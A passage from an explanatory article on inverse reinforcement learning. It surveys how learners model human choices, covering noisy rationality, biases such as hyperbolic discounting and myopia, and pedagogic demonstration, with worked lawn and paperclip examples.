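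Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis solved the problem with "causal entropy", which measures the spread of each action given only what the person has seen so far. The learner averages over chance outcomes before it takes the exponential, and the short cut's probability falls to 0.27. The resulting soft Bellman equation is the same one that Rust derived in the 1980s by assuming that people act partly for reasons the observer cannot see. Economists therefore treat the extra 0.69 points as a real benefit, since a person with more options is more likely to find one that suits them that day. Rawat and Rust say it is unclear why anyone would value the entropy of their own choices for its own sake.

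Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS devices recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which the researchers described by features such as speed limit, number of lanes and type of turn. They fitted each model to a fifth of the usable trips, then used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

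| Model | Share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Step-by-step noise | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Whole-route noise | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Both noisy models did better than the margin method, and the whole-route model typically gave the drivers' actual routes almost three times the probability that the step-by-step model did. But guessing the fastest route was also right for most of the distance. The test measured only prediction, so it can't show whether the models identified what the drivers cared about.

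### Careless people and mild preferences

A person with β = 1 who loses 2 points on the grass takes the pavement 88% of the time. So does a person with β = 0.1 who loses 20 points, because the second person minds the grass ten times as much but chooses ten times as carelessly. Pitis states the general result that choices identify only the product of β and the scale of the reward. The two appear in the formula only multiplied together, so more data cannot separate them. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) finds the same ambiguity in competitive games, and warns that a learner that assumes the wrong level of noise will recover rewards of the wrong size.

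The usual solution is to fix the scale by convention. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) sets the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, while *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the reward weights to add up to 1. Researchers can then fit a definite value of β to data, but that value depends on the convention.

For a machine that serves one person, the ambiguity is mostly harmless, because doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged. It matters more when a machine has to weigh one person's wishes against another's. If two neighbours both keep to the pavement on 88% of their walks, the learner cannot tell whether they mind the grass equally or one minds it far more but is more often distracted. Setting both their reward scales to run from 0 to 1 treats them as equals by assumption.

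Even with the scale fixed, different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of each action's probability is a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly. In the lawn example, it gives −0.13 for stepping onto the pavement, −2.13 for stepping onto the grass and 0 for reaching the bus stop. The 2-point penalty for grass is right, but the wish to catch a bus is missing, as it was under perfect rationality. A learner that relied on this reward would predict the walks correctly while the bus stop stayed in place, but incorrectly if it moved.

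Observing the person in different environments helps here too. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments can determine the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments. The learner tries each one in turn, then returns to those where it has most left to learn. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments. Their main analysis assumes that the learner knows β.

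### Options that are nearly the same

The most important structural objection to the formula dates from 1960, when the economist Gérard Debreu reviewed Luce's book. In the best-known version, a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. Luce's axiom requires the car and the red bus to stay equally likely, and the blue bus is as good as the red one, so each option now has a probability of 1/3. The predicted probability of driving has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, although only the color of some buses has changed.

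Pitis gives a modern example in which a language model chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of them paraphrases of each other. The formula assigns a combined 91% of the probability to the paraphrases and 9% to the only real alternative.

Duplicates distort inference as well as prediction. In the lawn example, suppose the learner counts three parallel lines across the grass as separate options at the corner. With β = 1, the chance of taking the pavement is 0.25 if the grass is allowed and 0.71 if it is not. When the learner sees the person on the pavement, its probability that the grass is allowed falls to 0.26, compared with 0.36 for a single line, although only the list of options has changed. As the learner divides the grass more finely, this probability falls towards 0.12.

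One remedy from economics, McFadden's nested logit model of 1978, sorts the options into groups. The person first chooses between pavement and grass, then picks a route across the grass, so an extra route takes most of its probability from the other grass routes. This works when the groups are obvious, but a robot arm can move along a continuous range of paths with no natural boundaries.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a remedy for continuous choices. Their model, LESS (short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), divides each path's usual weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

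P(path) ∝ exp(reward of path) / Σ similarity(path, other path)

The sum includes the path itself. Similarity is greatest when two paths have the same features, such as distance from an obstacle, and falls smoothly as the features diverge. Three identical paths each get a third of the weight, so together they count as one.

Bobu and colleagues compared the models in an online study with 77 usable participants. One group chose between two equally short paths around an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 had two extra paths on the right, similar to the original right-hand path. The standard formula predicted that the share going left would drop to 23%, while LESS predicted no change. The actual share was 41%. This differs significantly from the standard prediction but not from the LESS prediction, though the study was too small to detect a modest error in LESS. Participants also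 favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

The researchers then simulated people who followed one model or the other, and had a learner infer what they wanted. The learner's inferences were more accurate when it assumed the model that had generated the behaviour. A learner using the standard formula learns too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives and too much from one with few.

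Twelve people also guided a real robot arm as it carried a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. A learner cannot list every path the arm could take, so it works from a random sample, and its conclusions may depend on which paths the sample contains. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions from one sample to the next when the samples held 10 to 100 paths. With 300 or more, the two models were equally consistent. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, LESS was less consistent than the other model with small samples. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the experiment could not show which model's conclusions were more accurate.

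## From 2015: writing known biases into the model

Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, so it gives the better of two options the higher probability for any positive β. A learner that assumes this model must conclude that people like best whatever they choose most often. If someone gives in to the same temptation every day, the learner infers that they want to, and more days of observation only make it more confident. A negative β doesn't solve the problem, because it describes a person who tends to choose the worse option in every situation.

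Shah and colleagues note that a model of random error cannot distinguish between two explanations for a graduate student missing a paper deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Anyone who knows that people tend to underestimate such tasks will pick the first explanation.

In 2015 Evans and colleagues built known biases into a learner's model of a person. They kept the exponential formula for the final choice among actions but changed the values that go into it. The person in their model can hold false beliefs and can discount the future in a way that leads them to abandon their own plans.

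### A person who thinks the lawn is flooded

In this model, a person who is unsure about the world assigns a probability to each way it might be, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as they observe more. They value each action by its average result under those probabilities. If the probabilities are wrong, a sensible choice can work against what the person wants.

Suppose the person at the corner of the lawn wrongly believes that it is flooded. They will always take the pavement, whether or not walking on the grass is allowed, so both probabilities in Bayes' rule are 1:

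P(allowed | pavement) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2

The learner started at 1/2 and correctly stays there after the walk. A learner that assumed perfect rationality would have moved to 1/3, and one that assumed noisy rationality with β = 1 would have moved to 0.36. Both errors grow with each walk. After ten walks, these two learners would be almost certain that the grass is off limits, when the probability should still be 1/2.

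A learner usually doesn't know what the person believes, so Evans and colleagues have it infer beliefs and preferences together. Say the learner gives even odds that the person believes in the flood, and otherwise takes them for a perfect chooser who breaks ties evenly. If the grass is allowed, the chance of a walk on the pavement is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and one walk gives

P(allowed | pavement) = 0.75 / (0.75 + 1) = 0.43

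Further walks push this towards 1/3 but never below it, because a belief in the flood would explain any number of walks equally well under either rule. At that point, telling the person that the lawn is dry and seeing what they do next would be more informative than watching them for another month.

### Giving in to temptation

The discount factor γ shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay. Psychologists have found that people's discounting is often closer to a hyperbola, in which a reward at delay d counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value and k sets how steeply they discount. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. With k = 1 and delays in days, someone would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, however, they would switch to the $100.

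Evans and colleagues write the value of an action as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

U is the reward, and d is the delay between planning and the action. The average is over what might happen next, including the person's own next action a′, so we also have to specify how people predict their own actions. A naive person assumes that their future self will weigh things as they do now. A sophisticated person knows that their future self will measure delay from its own present, with d reset to 0.

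In the paper's example, Alice and Beth are looking for lunch. Both would be better off at a vegetarian cafe, and the shortest route there passes a donut shop. Suppose the donuts give 10 points on arrival and take away 8 one step later, while the cafe gives 6 on arrival and 6 more one step later. Without discounting, the cafe is worth 12 points and the donuts 2. Suppose also that the cafe is one step past the donut shop and that k = 1.

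| Alice's position | Value of the donut shop | Value of the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps before the donut shop | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 2 steps before | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 1 step before | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| At its door | 6 | 5 |

Alice is naive. She sets out for the cafe, prefers it all the way to the donut shop, and then goes in for donuts. Beth is sophisticated and predicts that she would do the same if she walked past the shop. Eating donuts there is worth 0.9 to her at the start, so she takes a route to the cafe that is two steps longer but avoids the door, which is worth 1.6. Without that route, her best choice would be to go straight to another branch of the donut shop, which is only two steps away and worth 1.3.

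Alice's walk is an inefficient way to reach either place. If she wanted donuts, the other branch was nearer, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept going. A learner without a model of temptation has to attribute the walk to a great deal of noise. The learner in the paper finds two good explanations: Alice's choices are very noisy, or she is naive and values the cafe more than the donuts. In the second case, the strength of the temptation limits how much more she can value the cafe, because she would have resisted if the gap were too large. Her behavior would not have revealed this limit if she were fully consistent.

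### Comparison with human judges

Evans and colleagues had no true preferences to check these inferences against, so they asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen the walker choose the cafe twice before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation (for Alice's route) or avoided it (for Beth's).

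The second experiment removed that background, and participants wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. They mostly mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences, for example that Alice didn't know about the nearer branch, or that Beth was heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. Temptation was a less common explanation. It also scored lower in the model, because it fits the routes only for a narrow range of preferences. The model's three best explanations matched the participants' in both cases.

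In the third experiment, 50 participants saw a walker choose donuts twice and the cafe once, reaching the cafe by Beth's roundabout route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54% of the participants thought so. A learner that counts visits would infer a preference for donuts. The agreement between 0.59 and 54% is less impressive than it looks, because one number is a degree of belief and the other a share of people. With a reported margin of 7 points, the participants may also have been evenly split. But about half of them inferred a preference for the less frequent choice, which noisy rationality never allows. The paper calls for a better standard than human judgement, which is needed because people may share the same mistaken theory of one another.

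### The same habits with different wishes

Even if we know exactly how a person discounts future rewards, we may not be able to tell what they want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining is worth −1, exercising −16, and the benefit afterwards 30. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person would like to join and exercise. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive person pays for the membership and never uses it, while a sophisticated one doesn't join. The paper adds a third type, the resolute person, who joins and then exercises because that was the plan.

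Now compare the naive person with somebody quite different, who enjoys signing up for things and gets nothing out of exercise:

| | Joining | Exercising | Benefit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Likes signing up | 1 | −1 | 0 |

For both of them, joining is worth 1 point more than staying away, and once they have joined, exercising is worth 1 point less than going home. Noisily rational versions of the two would therefore join and skip the exercise with the same probabilities. Yet without discounting, the first would gain 13 points from joining and exercising, while the second would do best to join and go home, so a machine that urged both to exercise would help only the first.

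Skalse and Abate prove that this is the normal situation. In almost any environment where every episode ends after a limited number of steps, for each reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The exception is when the two kinds of discounting treat the first step of delay identically. The result holds for naive, sophisticated and resolute people, even with unlimited data. Observers can still use other evidence, and most would guess that a person who joins a gym wants to get fit, but that guess comes from their prior beliefs.

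### Wrong ideas about how the world responds

Alice may be wrong about which shops are open. People can also be wrong about what their actions do, as when a driver brakes too late because they misjudge how the car will stop on a wet road. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models such a person as noisily rational given their own beliefs about how the world works. The person's Q-values still follow from the soft Bellman equation, but with the transition probabilities the person believes in instead of the real ones.

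The learner first watches the person do tasks whose rewards it already knows, and looks for the beliefs that make the person's actions most probable. It then holds those beliefs fixed and infers the reward in new tasks. The first stage needs known rewards because, without further assumptions, the learner cannot separate what people want from how they plan by watching behaviour alone. Even with known rewards, one task is too few. A person trying to reach a flag might believe that every action leads straight to it, and that belief would explain anything they did. Reddy and colleagues rule out such answers by using several tasks, or by assuming that the person's beliefs are fairly close to the truth.

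In a simulated grid world, an ordinary IRL algorithm failed to learn the rewards of people with false beliefs about movement. It recovered them accurately once it had the beliefs from the first stage. A rival method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The learner found that their actions would have suited a slower version of the game. It used this to work out what each player expected a key press to do, then fired whichever thruster would actually have that effect. With this help, players landed significantly more often, and their agreement with the statement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point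 scale.

This shows that the fitted beliefs were useful, but it may not show that the players held them. The paper acknowledges that people who understand the physics perfectly may still plan with a simplified version because the real one is too hard to compute. Slow reactions could produce much the same behavior. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help any player.

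People can also plan badly because they overlook things. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans using only some of the objects on the road. The value of each possible selection of objects is the reward the driver would actually get by planning with it, minus 1 for every object it contains, so a parked car that can't affect the route isn't worth including. The model adjusts this value for biases towards or away from certain kinds of object. For example, a driver from southern California may overlook ice that a driver from North Dakota would notice. The probability of each selection then follows the exponential formula.

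On the paper's simplest road, a car on an ice patch slides sideways 40% of the time, and hitting a parked car carries a 100-point penalty. A driver moderately biased against noticing ice crosses one patch but avoids the more dangerous one, while a strongly biased driver crosses both.

Banerjee and colleagues generated behaviour from 1,000 simulated drivers and tried to recover their biases. This worked well for ice and traffic cones but less well for parked cars, because hitting a parked car is so serious that nearly every driver watches for them, whatever their bias. In ten traffic scenes from recordings by the self-driving car company Waymo, the method recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from the equivalent of 12 minutes' driving each.

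They also gave 100 trips by one inattentive driver to an ordinary IRL method. This method could adjust the noise, the discounting and a bonus for driving on ice, but it still fitted the trips badly. Its simulated driver was more erratic than the original and sometimes never reached the destination. It also mostly used one of the two ice patches, while the original driver had crossed both about equally often. A more flexible reward function might have fitted better, but it would still have described a driver who likes ice. Their own method was given the true reward and had to find the bias, which is the reverse of value learning. The drivers in the experiment also fixed their attention at the start of each trip, so they could never notice the ice halfway.

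### Fear of bad outcomes

Most IRL methods assume that people care only about average results. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise, while a safe route always earns 4. The shortcut is better on average, so if someone takes the safe route, the learner will infer that the shortcut's prize is worth less than 8 points to them, when they may just dislike gambling.

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, let the learner infer a person's attitude to risk along with their cost function. Under one attitude they consider, conditional value at risk, a person judges a choice by the average of the worst share α of its possible outcomes. With α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks the person gives more weight to the worst outcomes. With α = 0.5, the short cut is worth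 0.

Every attitude in this family is equivalent to taking the average under the worst of several sets of probabilities. The family can therefore describe people who don't trust the odds as well as people who fear losing. In a classic experiment, people prefer betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to betting on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. Planning for the worst mixture can explain this preference for both colours, which no single estimate of the mixture can do.

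Ten people drove in a simulator behind an erratic car, trying to stay close without hitting it. Using one minute of each person's driving, the learning algorithm reproduced styles from very cautious to risk-neutral. It predicted their driving better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible. The experiment couldn't settle whether such caution is a bias. A machine that treats it as an error will take risks for people that they would have refused.

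### One bias, one term

By the end of the 2010s researchers had models of several biases, but each came with its own task and algorithm, which made it hard to say how much any of them mattered. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, put them on a common footing by starting from the Bellman equation, which they write as

V(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

The maximum is over actions and the sum over next states. Each bias alters one part of the equation:

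| Bias | Part altered | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Discounting | A smaller γ, or a plan that stops after h steps |
| Optimism | Probabilities | P · exp(ω(r + γV)), rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Illusion of control | Probabilities | P to the power n, rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Loss aversion | Reward | log(1 + gain) for gains, −c · log(1 + loss) for losses |

On the icy morning, a step towards the pavement ends on the grass one time in ten. If the grass is off limits, reaching the pavement is worth 9 and slipping onto the grass is worth 7. Someone with an illusion of control of n = 2 squares the probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, and rescales them, so they expect to slip only 1.2% of the time. An optimist with ω = 1 expects to slip 1.5% of the time, because the formula inflates the probability of the outcome they prefer. A pessimist with ω = −1 expects to slip 45% of the time. For a loss-averse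 person with c = 2, the 2-point penalty feels like −2.2 and the 10 points at the bus stop feel like 2.4, so the penalty weighs almost as much as the reward.

The paper treats noisy rationality in the same way, by replacing the maximum with an average that favours better actions. It also includes hyperbolic discounting and a bias towards judging an experience by its best moment instead of its total.

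Chan and colleagues simulated all the people in the study because, they explain, experimenters cannot assign a bias to a real person, and nobody knows a real person's true reward function, which is needed to score the learner. They generated 20 random decision problems with 10 states and two actions, each action leading to one of two random next states. Three of the states gave rewards, and each reward could take four values, which makes 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so any failure came from the behaviour or the human model, not from approximation.

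The score was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. A learner that ignored the behaviour and kept an even prior over 64 candidates would score log 64, or 4.16.

### What it costs to call a bias noise

Chan and colleagues first had the learner treat every biased person as noisily rational with β = 10. The damage was much larger than any difference between biases when the learner used the correct model. In some cases the learner did worse than if it had observed nothing and kept its prior.

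They illustrate this with a myopic person on a frozen lake, where a small reward is nearby and a large one is farther away. The person plans only a few steps ahead, so never considers the large reward and heads for the small one. A learner that models the person as noisily rational assumes that the person saw both rewards, and concludes that the distant one can't be worth much more than the near one. It therefore misses what a helpful machine would most need to know, that the person would love to be told about the distant reward.

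A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed random noise. This held even when the learner confused two forms of myopia, assuming that the person discounted the future heavily when they actually stopped planning after a fixed number of steps, or the reverse. Rough psychological knowledge can therefore be useful. But each simulated person had only one bias, and the learner already knew which kind to look for. Real people have several biases at once, including some that nobody has identified. The results also don't show that small errors in strength are always harmless. Theorists began to derive bounds on the effects of such errors in 2022.

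Real people do seem to plan with limited foresight. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Their method fits one reward function and several planners. Each planner adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything later. Another component weights the planners according to the current situation, so the model can represent a person who looks far ahead on an empty road but only a moment ahead when a car is coming.

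On new episodes, the method correctly predicted pedestrians' next action 64.7% of the time and drivers' 71.8% of the time, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. The foresight it inferred also correlated with people's answers to questionnaires about anxiety and impulsiveness, which suggests that it measures something real about them. The reward function it learned was consistent with the standard method's, so the better human model improved predictions in these two tasks without much changing the account of what people wanted.

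### When a bias gives more away

The other main result in Chan and colleagues is that a biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one, if the learner models the bias correctly. With 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except loss aversion had some strength at which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational person. Optimism with ω = 3.16 was the most informative. The second most informative was n = 0.1, which is the opposite of an illusion of control because the person thinks all the possible outcomes of an action are about equally likely.

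The lawn example shows how this can happen. When roadworks make the pavement three steps longer, a rational person crosses the grass whether or not it carries a 2-point penalty, because the detour would lose them more points. A learner therefore can't tell from their route whether crossing is allowed. A very myopic person considers only the next step, which loses no points on the pavement and either 0 or 2 on the grass. They always take the pavement when the grass is off limits, and half the time when it is allowed. If they walk on the grass, a learner that accounts for their myopia can infer with certainty that it is allowed.

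Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in a driving simulation. A driver wanted to merge into a lane between two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the learner had to work out which of four weights the driver put on speed. The drivers planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity of the inferred weights to the true ones (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
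| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

With four candidates, a learner that knows nothing scores log 4, or 1.386. The learner watching the most far-sighted driver scored 1.383, so it had found out almost nothing. All four versions of that driver merged in much the same way. The short-sighted drivers behaved differently depending on their weights, and those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake. This brought the loss down to 0.690, about what the learner would score if it had narrowed four candidates to two. (The similarity column comes from a different inference method, which ran on a single setting of the weights.)

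The paper also proves that the gap can be arbitrarily large. The proof uses a choice between an option worth some positive whole number of points and an option worth nothing. A rational person always picks the first, so the learner can't tell what the number is. A noisily rational person sometimes picks the second by mistake, and the learner can work out the number from how often this happens. The proof assumes that the learner knows β and the exact frequency of these mistakes.

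*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about people who face uncertainty. It considers yes-or-no decisions in which the person trades one kind of mistake against another, such as a doctor's decision whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. It proves that greater uncertainty makes it easier to learn how the person weighs the two mistakes. A doctor who is sure of every diagnosis never has to choose which mistake to risk. With enough uncertainty, the learner can identify the trade-off exactly, even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

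The short-sighted drivers' behavior revealed so much about what they wanted that Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act myopically when they demonstrate a task to a robot. Someone who followed that advice would be choosing actions to teach the robot, and the robot would need another human model to interpret those actions.

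## From 2016: assuming people are teaching

People often act differently when someone is learning from them, but the human models described so far assume that they don't. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of preparing a chicken. A cook who is just making dinner works as efficiently as hygiene allows. In front of a novice, the cook might conspicuously wash their hands after touching the raw meat, to teach the novice to keep it away from other food.

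Psychologists had already modelled how people teach with examples. Suppose a teacher wants to convey the idea of even numbers with three examples. If they draw the examples at random, with replacement, from a fixed set of even numbers, they are as likely to get 2, 2 and 2 as 2, 18 and 202 in that order. But a pupil who sees 2, 2 and 2 will probably think the idea is "the number 2". A good teacher chooses examples that rule out the wrong ideas. Ho and colleagues tested whether people choose demonstrations this way.

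### Doing a task and showing it

In the main experiment, participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were eight possible reward functions. The 2-point penalty in the lawn example comes from this experiment.

After some practice, all the participants knew which colours were safe and could earn points worth 2 cents each. The "Do" group only had to cross the grid. The "Show" group had the same task, but the researchers told them that another person would watch their path and then cross a different grid. This person's points would be added to the participant's bonus. The results cover 58 people.

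| Average | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits that were to coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |

The Do group took efficient routes. People in the Show group made detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth across the border between two safe colours. Both groups won about the same number of points on their own grids, because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. The experiment therefore shows that people will teach when there is no penalty for it, but not how much they would give up to teach.

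In another experiment, 59 people walked to one of three possible goals. Two of the goals could be reached either by a route that also suited a different goal or by a less ambiguous one. The Show group took the less ambiguous route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the Do group, although arriving at the goal would have identified it anyway. Ho and colleagues prove for a small grid with two goals that a teacher should prefer the less ambiguous route. Someone heading for the other goal is less likely to take that route, so it is better evidence of the true goal.

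Ho and colleagues also ran a standard IRL algorithm on the paths from the coloured grid. The algorithm assumed that people were just doing the task, yet it recovered the rewards more accurately from the Show group's paths. A learner can therefore benefit from teaching even if it isn't designed to recognise it.

### A game in which only the person knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats teaching and learning as two halves of one problem. It starts from two objections to ordinary IRL. The first is that a robot that observes someone's morning routine and adopts their reward function will want coffee for itself, though this is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the person's reward. The second is that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A teacher might stop to show where the spare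 coffee is, or explain what to do if the pot has been left on the hotplate.

Their alternative is a game with two players, a person and a robot. It has states, actions and transition probabilities, like an MDP, but what happens next depends on both players' actions. The reward is

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ stands for what the person wants. Both players know the prior probabilities of the different values of θ, but only the person knows the true value. Each sees what the other does, and both receive the same reward. The rules don't tell the person to teach or the robot to learn. They have a reason to do both because a better-informed robot earns more for the two of them.

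In the paper's example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

A person acting as if they were alone would make two paperclips whenever θ is above 0.5, two staples whenever it is below, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two paperclips concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1. The average of that range is 0.75, so the robot makes 90 paperclips.

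Now suppose that θ is 0.51. The 90 paperclips are worth only 45.9 points, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. The person can avoid this loss by making one of each. They give up 0.02 points on their own turn, but the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which is worth 4.1 points more than the 90 paperclips.

Making one of each gives a total of 1 + 50 = 51 points, and making two paperclips gives 2θ + 90θ = 92θ. When θ is above 0.5, the person should therefore make one of each as long as θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. The same comparison with two staples gives a lower limit of 41/92, or about 0.446.

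This example proves the paper's main negative result, that when a robot expects a person to act as an expert would alone, doing so is not always the person's best response. Teaching helps only slightly here because it changes what the person does only when they are nearly indifferent. Averaged over all values of θ, it raises the total from 69 points to about 69.3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a case with more to teach. A simulated person steered a robot around a map for the first half of the game, and the robot then started from a random position and acted alone. The reward depended on 3 or 10 features of the map. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teacher chose a path that maximised

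reward along the path − η × (distance from the target feature totals)²

The target was the feature totals that the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true reward. The constant η set the weight the teacher gave to being informative. In the paper's illustration, this teacher visited both of the map's good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot inferred the reward more accurately from the teacher and lost less by acting on its estimate.

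The robot in this test assumed noisy rationality, and teaching worked best when it expected a moderate amount of noise. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour. When it expected nearly perfect behaviour, many different rewards led it to predict the same path, so the teacher had no way to show it which reward was correct.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well instead of ones that earn the most reward. A learner that treats those demonstrations as ordinary behaviour is using the wrong human model.

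### Reading a walk as a lesson

Ho and colleagues' formula for a teacher starts with a literal learner, which assumes that the person is simply pursuing the reward. The teacher favours demonstrations that would make this learner believe the truth:

P(demonstration | reward) ∝ P_literal(reward | demonstration)^α

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most convincing demonstration. With α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows the probability that they choose the most convincing one approaches 1. A pedagogic learner assumes the person chooses this way and applies Bayes' rule to these probabilities instead of the literal ones.

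In the lawn example, if a literal learner assumes that people choose perfectly and break ties evenly, a walk on the pavement again leads it to a probability of 1/3 that the grass is allowed. A walk on the grass leads it to a probability of 1.

A teacher with α = 1 chooses in proportion to these beliefs. If the grass is allowed, the pavement has a weight of 1/3 and the grass has a weight of 1, so the teacher takes the pavement with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4. If the grass is off limits, the teacher always takes the pavement, because a walk on the grass would convince the learner of the opposite. The pedagogic learner therefore calculates

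P(allowed | pavement) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1) = 1/5

The same walk is now stronger evidence that the grass is off limits, because if the grass were allowed, a teacher would probably have walked on it to show that.

This reasoning can continue, with a more sophisticated teacher choosing demonstrations to convince the pedagogic learner and a more sophisticated learner expecting this. Milli and Dragan write the recursion as two alternating steps. The first derives the learner's beliefs from the person's probabilities, and the second derives the person's next probabilities from those beliefs.

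| Rounds of teaching | Chance of taking the pavement if the grass is allowed | P(allowed) after a walk on the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (literal) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| 10 | 1/22 | 1/23 |

Each round adds 2 to the denominator in the last column, so the probability tends to 0. In the limit, the two players share a code in which the grass means "allowed" and the pavement means "not allowed". The probability falls faster when α is higher. After one round it is 1 / (2 + 3^α), which is 1/11 for α = 2 and practically zero for α = 10. Someone who takes the pavement out of habit, rather than to teach, will mislead this learner more than a literal learner. From 2019, researchers tested whether it is safe to assume that people are teaching.

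The formula counts only the learner's beliefs and leaves out the 2-point penalty for walking on forbidden grass, which has an odd effect when the literal learner expects mistakes. With β = 1, a literal person strays onto the grass on 12% of walks, but a teacher with α = 1 would walk on it 23% of the time. In a later version that Milli and Dragan use, the teacher earns the ordinary reward plus a bonus of κ times the increase in the literal learner's belief in the truth. κ sets how much reward the person will give up to teach.

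In Ho and colleagues' experiment, the original formula described the Show group better than noisy rationality did, even when the researchers put no limit on the noisy model's randomness. The unusual paths were therefore more than extra noise. But the teaching model had more adjustable numbers, and the researchers fitted it separately for each of the eight reward functions. The best value of α for the Show group ranged from 1 to 20, so the fit supports the general idea of teaching much better than it supports any particular strength of teaching.

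### Cooking with a robot

In most joint tasks, teaching is only a means to an end. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, model a person who wants the task done and teaches only when a better-informed robot would help. The person is noisily rational, but the value of an action now depends on what the robot believes:

P(a_H) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

Here b is the robot's current set of probabilities for the different values of θ. The model assumes that the person can work out these probabilities from the robot's behaviour, and treats the person's errors in doing so as part of the noise.

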